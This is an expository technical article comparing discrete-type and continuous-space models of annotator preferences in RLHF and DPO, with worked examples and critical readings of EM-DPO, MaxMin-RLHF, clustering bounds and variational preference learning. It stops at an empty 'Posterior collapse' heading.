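# Discrete annotator types and continuous preference spaces in learning from human feedback

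## What does it mean to treat annotators as types or as points in a space?

Methods for learning from human feedback train language models on people's judgements of their outputs. These people, called annotators, compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Annotators often disagree without being mistaken. For example, one may want a short answer while another wants the caveats. A method that models this disagreement must describe how people differ. A type model assumes that each annotator has one of a small number of hidden preference patterns. A continuous preference space gives each annotator their own position, which can fall between those patterns.

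### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a shortcut. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect annotators' choices, and fit a reward model: a function r(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

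P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal reward, the annotator is equally likely to choose either one, and when their rewards differ by 2, the annotator chooses the higher-reward response with probability 0.88. Fitting the reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model to increase the reward of its responses, minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model it started from. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was fitted on.

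Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalized problem has an exact solution. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/λ), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for r expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

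r(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

Here π is the trained model and π_ref the starting model. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Developers can therefore put the model's probabilities straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model itself to make the annotators' choices probable. (Rafailov and colleagues write β where λ stands above. Economists use β for a person's preference weights, and it has that meaning from here on.)

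Both routes fit one reward to everyone. The reward r(x, y) doesn't depend on who made the choice, so when two annotators choose differently on the same pair, their disagreement is treated as noise around a single shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context", meaning information that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that a reward fitted this way ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to leave that information out, even though the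 minority who need it lose far more than the majority gains.

The Borda count can also favour a response that few people much like. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common groups who judge summaries. The first group gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the rest 0. Short and long summaries have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones 1, yet DPO narrowly ranks medium summaries first, because they win about 50.3 per cent of their comparisons. Shirali and colleagues find a similar reversal in a Pew survey question they selected, which asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle.

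Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, still describes the dominant approach as training for a hypothetical "average user".

### One formula for both descriptions

To let annotators differ, the reward has to depend on the person. The simplest way is a linear reward, which Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use for their theoretical analysis:

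r = β·ψ(x, y)

The vector ψ(x, y) lists features of the response, such as its relevance, informativeness and style. The vector β lists how much a given annotator cares about each feature, and the dot product is the sum of the features weighted by β. Only β differs between annotators. This is a simplification, because it assumes that someone knows the relevant features in advance, but it lets us plot how annotators differ.

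The remaining ingredient is the mixing distribution f(β), which describes how common each set of weights is in the population. An annotator drawn at random prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = ∫ σ(β·[ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)]) f(β) dβ

The integral averages the Bradley–Terry probability over everyone's weights. Economists have used this construction since 1980, mostly for choices among more than two products, and call it mixed logit or random-coefficients logit. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, note that the mixing distribution may be continuous, such as a normal distribution, or may sit on a finite number of points. In the finite case the model also goes by the name of latent class model, and the integral shrinks to a sum:

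P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = η₁ σ(β₁·Δψ) + … + η_K σ(β_K·Δψ)

Here Δψ is the difference in features between the two responses, β₁ to β_K are the weights of the K types, and η₁ to η_K are the types' shares of the population. So a type model and a continuous model make the same assumption about how an individual chooses. They differ in f, which is a set of K weighted points in a type model and a density over the space in a continuous one. Some economists combine the two by fitting a few classes and allowing a continuous spread of tastes within each. Gârbacea draws users in much the same way, as clusters in distinct regions of a preference space.

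Either choice of f assumes that disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, but it may have other causes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include lapses of judgement and instructions that varied between batches of data in what they call hidden context. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds forced choice, where annotators who have no real preference between two responses must still pick one, and their picks look like disagreement. A model that includes all of these effects in f will overstate how much people differ, whether it uses types or a density.

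### An annotator between two types

Suppose only two features matter, brevity and caution, and β lists their weights in that order. Type A cares only about brevity and has β = (2, 0). Type B cares only about caution and has β = (0, 2). A third annotator cares moderately about both and has β = (1, 1).

All three annotators now compare two responses. The first is one unit briefer and one unit less cautious than the second, so the feature difference is (1, −1). The reward difference is 2 for type A, −2 for type B and 0 for the third annotator, so they choose the first response with probability 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50, respectively.

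A model with only types A and B, both learned correctly, might start by giving the third annotator an equal chance of being either. Each time she picks the briefer response in a pair of this kind, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that she is an A by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. Each time she picks the more cautious one, the odds fall by the same factor. After nine such pairs, she cannot have split her choices evenly. A split of five to four already gives a probability of 0.88 that she belongs to one type, and six to three gives odds of about 400 to 1. A split at least as uneven as six to three will occur by chance about half the time. The model will then predict that she takes her supposed type's side 88 per cent of the time, when she actually takes each side half the time. More comparisons of the same kind usually make the model more confident in its assignment, which is wrong whichever type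 it picks, because the gap between her two tallies tends to widen.

Suppose instead that her choices do balance, and the model leaves her at half A and half B. That looks like a position midway between the types, but it means something else. The model is saying that she is wholly an A or wholly a B and that it cannot tell which. The difference shows up in predictions for other pairs:

| Feature difference (brevity, caution) | Type A | Type B | Third annotator, β = (1, 1) | "Half A, half B" |
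|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (2, 0) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The half-and-half description predicts her choices correctly on the first and last pairs. On the middle pair, where one response is much briefer and the two are equally cautious, it gives a probability of 0.74, but her actual probability is 0.88. The half-and-half description averages two probabilities, while her probability comes from averaging two rewards and then applying σ. The results differ because σ is nonlinear.

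The same curvature explains why a single reward cannot describe a mixed population even in principle, which Shirali and colleagues prove in general. Suppose equal numbers of A and B compare three equally cautious responses, each one unit briefer than the last. The middle response beats the longest 69 per cent of the time, and the briefest beats the middle one 69 per cent of the time. Under a single Bradley–Terry reward, the briefest would then have to beat the longest 83 per cent of the time, but in this population it does so 74 per cent of the time.

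A type model can accommodate the third annotator in two ways. If many annotators are like her, fitting will pull the existing types towards the middle and make predictions worse for the real As and Bs. Alternatively, the developer can add a type at (1, 1), which fits her but still doesn't fit someone at (1.5, 0.5). The model also needs data from enough annotators to learn each new type.

A continuous model can place her at (1, 1) without any special provision. But nine choices give only a rough estimate of a person's position, so the model relies on the shape it assumes for f. If that shape is a normal distribution and the population is half As and half Bs, the fitted distribution peaks at (1, 1), where nobody is. Which error is worse depends on what real populations of annotators look like.

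### The concession and its defence

Chidambaram and colleagues treat annotators as types. Their method, EM-DPO, estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each of K types and trains a separate language model for each type. They posted the paper in October 2025, and it appeared in the 2026 proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on statistics and artificial intelligence, with an abstract that describes the same design. In the limitations section of the 2025 version, they concede that "in reality preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum". This concession applies to people like the third annotator, but their two experiments do not show what happens to such people, because the simulated annotators came from groups fixed in advance, four countries in one experiment and three invented personalities in the other.

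The paper defends the assumption of discrete types on the grounds that psychometrics, economics and recommender systems use such types as "standard approximations to continuous preference spaces", and that the assumption "improves interpretability and facilitates identification with limited data". The claims about standard practice, interpretability and identification need different kinds of evidence.

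The claim of precedent rests on one citation per field. The psychometrics citation is Hagenaars and McCutcheon (2002), *Applied Latent Class Analysis*, an edited volume that includes a chapter on preference data. Leo Goodman's opening chapter introduces classes to explain why two observed variables are related. In his example, parents' social position and mental health are related across 1,660 people, and he supposes two hidden kinds of family, "favorably endowed" and not, within which the relation would vanish. These classes are a hypothesis about what produced the data, not an approximation of a continuum. The economics citation is Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009). Its chapter *Mixed Logit*, cited here from the publisher's online edition as Train (2012), recommends mixed logit because it allows tastes to vary at random across people, and mixed logit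 covers both continuous and finite mixing distributions. The recommender systems citation is Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues (2001), *Item-based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, on a technique that uses similarities between items. The precedent would support EM-DPO if these fields use types to approximate a continuum and the approximation has served them well, but citing a textbook or a method doesn't establish either point.

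Whether a model is interpretable depends on the people who use it. A type model gives its developer a short list of K trained models, each with a population share, and the developer can read sample outputs from each one and try to say what its type wants. A continuous model represents each annotator's position as a row of numbers. Whether the short list leads to a correct understanding is an empirical question that Chidambaram and colleagues do not test. They measure accuracy, reward margins and regret (how much reward a group loses under a shared model compared with its own).

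One defence of types is that they allow "identification with limited data". A mixing distribution f is identified if no other distribution is compatible with unlimited data of the given kind, so the phrase is strictly a contradiction, but it has two sensible readings. If the data are limited per annotator, say to one comparison each from an endless supply of people, the question is whether f can be recovered at all. If the total amount of data is limited, the question is how precisely a developer can estimate f. Shirali and colleagues defend their use of types on grounds of the second kind, grouping people with similar rewards because learning a separate reward for every individual is impractical with finite data. The defence is weaker on the first reading. The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues borrow from economics to show when f is identified does not require types, and the population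 they use to show how identification fails with binary comparisons consists of exactly two types.

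## How does a model with discrete annotator types work?

A type model has to learn which annotators belong to each type and what each type prefers. Either task would be easy if the other were already done. If a developer knew everyone's type, they could train one language model per type on its members' choices. If they already had those models, they could check which one best predicts a given annotator's choices. EM-DPO starts from a rough guess and alternates between the two tasks. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximization (EM), and its two halves the E-step and the M-step.

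### One round of EM-DPO

EM-DPO needs choices labelled with the annotator who made them. Chidambaram and colleagues make K copies of the fine-tuned starting model, one for each type, and give every type an equal share of the population, so η_k = 1/K. If an annotator saw a set S of responses to prompt x and picked y_w, copy k gives that choice the probability

P_k(y_w | x, S) = exp(λ ℓ_k(y_w)) / [sum over all y in S of exp(λ ℓ_k(y))], with ℓ_k(y) = log [π_k(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

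For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula using DPO's reward, and for three, it gives the probability that the annotator picks y_w as the best. Here λ is DPO's penalty weight, which Chidambaram and colleagues write as β. Their β is not the vector of an annotator's preference weights.

λ still affects how types are learned, because the gap in reward between two responses is λ times their gap in ℓ. If two responses differ by 5 in ℓ, the copy gives the better one a probability of 0.62 when λ is 0.1, the value in the experiments, and 0.99 when λ is 1. The formula above follows the derivation in the paper's appendix. The algorithm in the main text leaves λ out, which amounts to setting it to 1 and would make the E-step's probabilities for people's types much too extreme. *MixDPO* (2026) makes λ random to allow for preferences of varying strength. As long as λ stays positive, every draw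 ranks two responses in the same order, so this randomness cannot represent annotators with opposite preferences.

The E-step applies Bayes' rule to each annotator. If annotator i has made m choices, the probability that she belongs to type k is

γ_ik = η_k P_k(choice 1) × … × P_k(choice m) / [the same product summed over all K types]

The prompt probabilities cancel out of this formula because Chidambaram and colleagues assume that annotators receive prompts at random, regardless of their type. This assumption is reasonable when the developer assigns the prompts, but doubtful when annotators write their own, because what people ask about may be related to what they like.

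The M-step then sets each new share η_k to the average of γ_ik over all annotators. It also trains each model copy k with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting annotator i's choices in proportion to γ_ik. The copies can be separate models or share some parameters. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds with Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters.

Suppose there are two types with equal shares, and an annotator has made three choices. Copy A gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and copy B gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so

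γ_A = (0.5 × 0.336) / (0.5 × 0.336 + 0.5 × 0.060) = 0.85

The next M-step weights her choices by 0.85 when training copy A and by 0.15 when training copy B. If type A made up only a fifth of the population, the same three choices would give γ_A = 0.58, because under Bayes' rule, a rarer type needs more evidence to reach the same probability.

The procedure can't start from K identical copies, because they would stay identical. All K would assign the same probability to any given choice, so the E-step would return 1/K for every annotator and the M-step would train every copy on the same weighted data. Chidambaram and colleagues make the copies differ by using K-means, which groups points by distance, to make the initial assignments. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may settle at a saddle point, where the likelihood stops improving although a better solution exists.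 They suggest starting from annotators' demographics or a language model's guesses instead, but do not report how much the results change with the starting point.

EM-DPO treats type as a lasting property of a person, so it multiplies probabilities over all of that person's choices. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) uses a similar alternation but computes the probabilities separately for each comparison. Each of its data points contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but doesn't identify the annotator, so its components are kinds of comparison rather than kinds of people.

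### How EM treats an annotator between the types

Take again type A, who cares only about brevity and has β = (2, 0), and type B, who cares only about caution and has β = (0, 2). A new annotator cares about both but leans slightly towards brevity, with β = (1.2, 0.8). When one response is a unit briefer and a unit less cautious than the other, her reward difference is 0.4 and she picks the briefer one 60 per cent of the time. Type A would do so 88 per cent of the time and type B 12 per cent. If her choices split exactly as expected and the types have equal shares, the E-step gives:

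| Comparisons | Briefer response chosen | Probability of type A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.9997 |
| 30 | 18 | 0.999994 |

Each choice still multiplies or divides the odds by 7.4, so a steady 60–40 split raises them without limit. Yet copy A keeps predicting an 88 per cent chance of a choice that the annotator makes only 60 per cent of the time. The probability γ measures only how well a type describes the annotator relative to the other types, so it can approach 1 for a type that describes her badly if the others describe her worse.

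The type an annotator is assigned to depends on which comparisons she is shown. Suppose another annotator has β = (0.9, 1.1), so she cares slightly more about caution than brevity, but the two responses in every pair she sees are equally cautious and differ by two units of brevity. She picks the briefer response 86 per cent of the time. Type A would pick it 98 per cent of the time, and type B, who doesn't care about brevity, 50 per cent. Over many such comparisons, EM will assign her to type A.

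In a full run, EM also updates the types. The M-step trains copy A on this annotator's choices at almost full weight, which moves A closer to her preferences. If annotators are spread across the whole space between A and B and each has made many comparisons, EM will divide them somewhere near the middle, and each copy will learn roughly the average taste of its half. Two people just either side of the dividing line would then get noticeably different models, although they want almost the same thing. Adding types makes the differences between neighbouring models smaller, and economists have studied how many types a continuous population needs.

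### Simulated countries and simulated personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on two simulated populations. The first is based on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of poll results by country. The 1,500 training annotators come from Britain (15 per cent), Indonesia (20), Mexico (30) and Pakistan (35), and each answers 32 questions. For every question, the simulation draws the preferred answer from the country's poll results and picks the rejected answer at random from the others. In Mexico, for example, 84 per cent support using the army to fight drug traffickers, so a simulated Mexican annotator gives that answer with probability 0.84. The researchers had GPT-4 rephrase each question ten times and reserved some of the phrasings for testing.

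The baseline of ordinary DPO trains one model for everyone. Another baseline, Cluster DPO, sorts annotators into two groups by the content of the texts they preferred and trains a model for each group. True-label DPO trains a model for each real country, which a developer without country labels couldn't do. The table gives accuracy before the slash and the reward margin after it. The reward margin is λ times the difference in ℓ between the chosen and the rejected response, averaged over a group's choices.

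| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-label DPO | 0.703 / 0.733 | 0.740 / 1.302 | 0.738 / 1.233 | 0.779 / 1.183 |
| EM-DPO | 0.710 / 0.853 | 0.715 / 1.474 | 0.747 / 1.558 | 0.767 / 1.617 |
| Cluster DPO | 0.702 / 0.750 | 0.718 / 1.228 | 0.747 / 1.307 | 0.765 / 1.163 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.681 / 0.613 | 0.732 / 1.139 | 0.754 / 1.187 | 0.754 / 1.187 |

EM-DPO has the largest margins for all four countries, but its accuracy is higher than ordinary DPO's only for Britain and Pakistan. Average accuracy, weighted by the countries' shares, is 74.2 per cent for EM-DPO, 73.9 for ordinary DPO and 74.8 for true-label DPO. Knowing the countries perfectly therefore improves accuracy by less than one percentage point, so no method of finding types is likely to help much on this dataset. The paper gives no error bars. It lists 256 evaluation examples among its settings,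 and if each accuracy in the table was computed from that many, its standard error is nearly three points.

Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO has larger margins than true-label DPO because it found structure within the countries. The larger margins may also come from EM-DPO's several rounds of training, since a model that moves further from its starting point can have larger margins without ranking any more pairs correctly. The scoring also favours methods with more models, because each group's score comes from whichever model has the highest margin on that group's own evaluation data. The results therefore don't show whether EM-DPO would match a new annotator with the right model.

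The second population uses MPI, a set of 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of the "big five" personality traits. Chidambaram and colleagues invented three personalities, each a vector of weights on the five traits. P1 is (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), P2 is its exact opposite, and P3 is (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). They make up 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the annotators. Each annotator chooses once, from either two phrases (binary) or three (ternary). They included P1 and P2 because binary choices can't reveal an opposite pair when each annotator makes only one choice.

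| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-label DPO | 0.760 / 0.977 | 0.773 / 1.226 | 0.710 / 0.696 |
| EM-DPO, ternary | 0.584 / 0.152 | 0.584 / 0.423 | 0.634 / 0.729 |
| EM-DPO, binary | 0.515 / 0.116 | 0.550 / 0.134 | 0.651 / 0.585 |
| Cluster DPO, ternary | 0.560 / 0.246 | 0.562 / 0.257 | 0.591 / 0.688 |
| Cluster DPO, binary | 0.544 / 0.222 | 0.547 / 0.223 | 0.584 / 0.546 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.532 / 0.031 | 0.512 / 0.020 | 0.666 / 0.228 |

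The table only partly supports Chidambaram and colleagues' description of ternary EM-DPO as the best performer on both measures. Among the methods without labels, it is the most accurate for P1 and P2. For P3, binary EM-DPO is more accurate, and ordinary DPO is more accurate still. For P1, both versions of Cluster DPO have larger margins than ternary EM-DPO. Weighted by the personalities' shares, ternary EM-DPO's accuracy is 60.4 per cent, compared with 58.0 for both binary EM-DPO and ordinary DPO and 74.4 for true-label DPO. Ternary EM-DPO therefore closes about a seventh of the gap between one shared model and models trained with the true labels.

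Ordinary DPO probably does well on P3 because the population was built with equal shares of P1 and P2, whose preferences are opposite. Their binary choices cancel exactly on every pair, so P3's preferences are the only consistent ones left in the data.

Within each simulated country or personality, the annotators have no lasting differences. Each simulated Mexican's answer is a fresh draw from the same poll results, so an annotator who opposes using the army is no more likely than another to oppose related policies. Everyone with personality P1 has the same five weights. Testing the assumption of discrete types would require drawing annotators' weights from a continuous distribution and checking how well the K models match the preferences of annotators who fall between them.

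### Choosing the number of types

Chidambaram and colleagues treat K as a setting to tune. They train EM-DPO with different values of K and score each version on validation data from every group. Accuracy shows no trend as K changes, but in both experiments reward margins either peak at K = 4 or rise only slightly beyond it, so they use four types. Four matches the number of countries in one dataset, but the other dataset was generated from only three personalities. The selected K is the point at which extra models stopped raising the margin much, so a developer can't take it as a count of the kinds of people in the data.

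The score also tends to rise with the number of types, because it uses the best of the K models for each group. In practice, a developer wouldn't know the groups from which to draw the validation data. Chidambaram and colleagues answer that K = 4 was best whichever group they used, so the make-up of the validation data wouldn't have changed the choice of K in these two cases.

Each added type requires training and storing another language model, so memory grows in proportion to K. Computation grows at least as fast, since EM may need more rounds when there are more types. In these experiments, one DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight H100 processors. Each extra type would require more memory and computation with larger language models, so the choice of K may depend on the available hardware as well as on the annotators.

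### Merging the type models into one

A developer who can't tell which type a new user belongs to needs a single model for everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues build one by minimizing the largest regret, meaning the reward a type loses by sharing a model. DPO expresses rewards through the models' probabilities, so they can compute regret without a separate reward model:

R_k(π) = (average of λ ℓ_k over responses from π_k) − (average of λ ℓ_k over responses from π)

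The shared model π should make the largest of these regrets as small as possible, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training alternates between updating the model and updating a set of weights on the types, which start out equal. The model trains for a few batches of DPO, in which each annotator's choices count according to the weights of the types she probably belongs to. The method then measures each type's regret, raises the weights of the types with the most regret, and repeats. This is a shortcut for the exact method, which would generate new responses throughout training and score them under all K models. A third version finds the best fixed proportions for mixing the K existing models instead of training a new one, and draws each response from one of them at random in those proportions.

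The obvious alternative is to maximize the reward of the worst-off type, as *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) had proposed. The two rules can disagree. Suppose responses X and Y have rewards of 10 and 6 for one group, and 2 and 3 for another. The lowest reward is 2 under X and 3 under Y, so the max–min rule picks Y, although this lowers the first group's reward by 4 and raises the second's by only 1. The largest regret is 1 under X and 4 under Y, so the regret rule picks X. If we added 10 to both of the second group's rewards, its members would make the same choices, because Bradley–Terry depends only on differences in reward, but the max–min rule would switch to X. The regret rule avoids this problem, though it still gives more influence to groups that choose more decisively, since their fitted rewards are further apart.

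*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that training objectives act as rules for combining people's preferences, even when nobody designed them to. With EM-DPO, designers at least choose this rule explicitly, in the merging step.

Merging also serves intermediate annotators better than assigning them to types does. Suppose rewards are linear, the fitted types are correct, and an annotator's weights are an average of the types' weights. Her reward for any response is then the same average of the types' rewards. Her best possible reward is at most that average of the types' best rewards, because no model can give a type more than its own best reward. Her regret, measured against her best possible reward, is therefore no larger than the largest regret among the types. This bound may not hold for an annotator outside the range of the types, such as one who cares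 about brevity far more than type A does.

The results below cover the four types that EM-DPO found in each dataset. For each response, uniform sampling picks one of the four type models at random and samples from it.

| Regret of | Merged model (min–max regret) | Ordinary DPO | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion data, type 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| Opinion data, type 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
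| Opinion data, type 3 | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| Opinion data, type 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personality data, type 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
| Personality data, type 2 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |
| Personality data, type 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
| Personality data, type 4 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the merged model reduces the largest regret by 46 per cent on the opinion data and by 17 per cent on the personality data. On the personality data, however, the fourth type does slightly worse than under ordinary DPO. The four MPI types can't match the three personalities one to one, so low regret for the fitted types doesn't guarantee low regret for the simulated people.

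### Hard clustering

EM-DPO uses soft clustering, which can split an annotator between types. Earlier methods used hard clustering, which assigns each annotator to a single type. Chakraborty and colleagues assign each annotator to whichever of the K reward models gives the highest probability to their choices, refit each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat. They then train a single language model by finding the group with the lowest expected reward at each step and updating the model to raise that group's expected reward.

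They also prove a lower bound on how far a model trained on a single reward falls short for a given group. This bound increases as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model was 67 per cent accurate for one group and 70 per cent for the other. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority.

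With 60 simulated annotators split evenly between two groups, hard clustering assigned every annotator to the correct group by the fourth round. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the resulting max–min model with single-reward models by measuring how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of an untuned baseline. On one pair of groups, the max–min model won 57.5 and 60.0 per cent of the time. A single-reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups won 56.0 and 52.0 per cent, and one trained on a ten-to-one mixture won 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. The equal mixture is the fairer comparison because the max–min model's data were also balanced. The test used 50 prompts, so these rates could have standard errors of up to about seven percentage points.

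Chidambaram and colleagues credit EM-DPO with better theoretical guarantees than hard clustering. This matters more when each annotator has made few choices. After one comparison, soft assignment preserves uncertainty about the annotator's type that hard assignment discards. After the 30 comparisons in the earlier example, γ was 0.999994, so the two methods would treat the annotator almost identically.

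Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analysed what hard clustering gains and loses. Their method gives all annotators' rewards the same d learned features. It can then either fit separate weights on those features for each person or sort people into K clusters with one set of weights each. With m comparisons per annotator, and leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, they prove that the average shortfall in reward under clustering is at most of the order

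[dK/m + (average misfit)²]^(1/4)

The misfit measures how differently a reward function can score an annotator's choices and the pooled choices of her cluster. Increasing K reduces the misfit, because clusters become more uniform, but increases the first term, because there is more to estimate. This is a bias–variance trade-off. More comparisons reduce only the first term, so if annotators differ continuously and K stays fixed, some misfit remains however many comparisons they make.

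With individual weights, the corresponding bound falls with the square root of m instead of the fourth root. When the terms in m dominate, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons per person with individual weights and sixteen times as many with clusters. This is only weak evidence against the idea that clustering needs less data, because both results are upper limits on the error, and Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. The result for individual weights also assumes that annotators' tastes are diverse enough to reveal all the shared features. Park and colleagues argue for clustering on the grounds that fine-tuning a language model for every individual may be impractical, which is a reason to limit the number of models but doesn't show that people come in types.

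The researchers tested both approaches on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five annotators who had labelled the most. Individual weights and two clusters both predicted choices significantly better than a single reward model when the researchers used Llama 3 8B and also trained its upper layers. Five people are too few to show whether a population has types, and few annotators supply thousands of comparisons.

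Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used more annotators from the same dataset. They learned a vector for each of 21 people, then divided the people into two groups and trained a reward model for each group. A single model ranked 52.1 per cent of test pairs correctly, while the two group models ranked 53.2 and 52.7 per cent correctly. The gains are small and reported without error bars, and all three accuracies are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

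The vectors are weak evidence that the groups exist. When Shashidhar and colleagues used vectors of eight numbers, the most similar pair of annotators had a cosine similarity of 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 annotators form 210 pairs, and about one pair would be that similar by chance if the vectors pointed in random directions. When they used vectors of sixteen numbers, different pairs were the most similar.

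## How does a model with a continuous preference space work?

Shashidhar and colleagues computed a vector for each annotator, but used it only to sort people into two groups. A continuous model treats the vector as the annotator's position in a preference space. It estimates this position from the annotator's choices, then uses it to compute a reward for any response. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses neural networks for both steps. Low-rank reward models use a weighted sum for the second step, which makes the first an ordinary statistical estimate.

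### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives each annotator a hidden vector z. The reward r(x, y, z) depends on the prompt x, the response y and this vector, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model as before.

Nobody observes z, so VPL infers it from comparisons that the annotator has already made. With language models, this works as follows:

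1. A pre-trained language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text.
2. A network called the encoder combines the embeddings of each pair with the annotator's choice, and then combines the results for all her comparisons.
3. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each coordinate of z. These define a Gaussian distribution q(z | D), where D stands for her past comparisons.
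4. To score a new response, the model draws a z from this distribution and passes it, together with the response's embedding, to a second network, the decoder. The decoder outputs the reward.

Ideally, training would make the recorded choices as probable as possible after averaging over all values of z. This is the mixed logit integral again, with z in place of β, and there is no practical way to compute it exactly when the reward is a neural network. VPL therefore maximizes a substitute for each annotator:

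[average of log P(her choices | z) over z drawn from q(z | D)] − κ KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when positions drawn from q predict her choices well. In the second term, p(z) is the prior, the distribution that the model assumes for someone whose choices it hasn't seen. It is usually a standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior. For one coordinate it equals

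½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, and it grows as the encoder moves the annotator away from the centre or narrows the range of places she might be. Its weight is κ. When κ = 1, the whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of her choices. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each annotator an isolated, exact position that fits her recorded choices but is no use for predicting any others.

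A normal prior on z doesn't force preferences to be normally distributed, because the decoder that maps z to reward functions can be nonlinear. For example, it could give one reward function to everyone whose first coordinate is positive and a different one to everyone else. The population would then consist of two types of equal size, even though z is continuous.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and the fitted rewards may have a much wider range for some values of z than for others. Poddar and colleagues found that these differences in range interfere with using the rewards to train one model for all annotators. They instead use the probability that the annotator would prefer the response to a randomly chosen alternative. This probability is a Borda count for a single person, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

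Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated annotators. In their Pets dataset, two kinds of user agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree on the order of the middle two. On the pairs they disagree about, a single reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 63 per cent of choices and VPL predicted all of them. In UF-P-2, built from GPT-4's ratings of responses, each user cares only about helpfulness or only about honesty. A single reward model predicted 50 per cent of these users' choices and VPL 75 per cent. With four kinds of user (UF-P-4), the figures were 53 and 61 per cent. The encoder saw only a few answers from each user, two to eight in the tests on GPT-4's ratings. VPL still beat a single reward model when the researchers reversed a quarter of these answers, and matched it when they reversed half, because the answers then contain no information about the user.

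These users come in two types, and none of them weighs helpfulness and honesty equally. A plot of the encoder's output shows a separate cluster for each type. As with EM-DPO, the experiments don't test annotators between the types. VPL can represent such annotators as positions between the clusters, but the decoder has learned little about that region, and the formula doesn't require the reward halfway between two positions to be close to the average of their rewards. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of large, realistic datasets from diverse users as a key limitation.

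Because the encoder returns a distribution over z, VPL can also select which comparisons to show users. It searches for the set whose answers would give the most information about z. In simulated robot tasks, this selection gave the same performance with half as many comparisons.

### Posterior collapse

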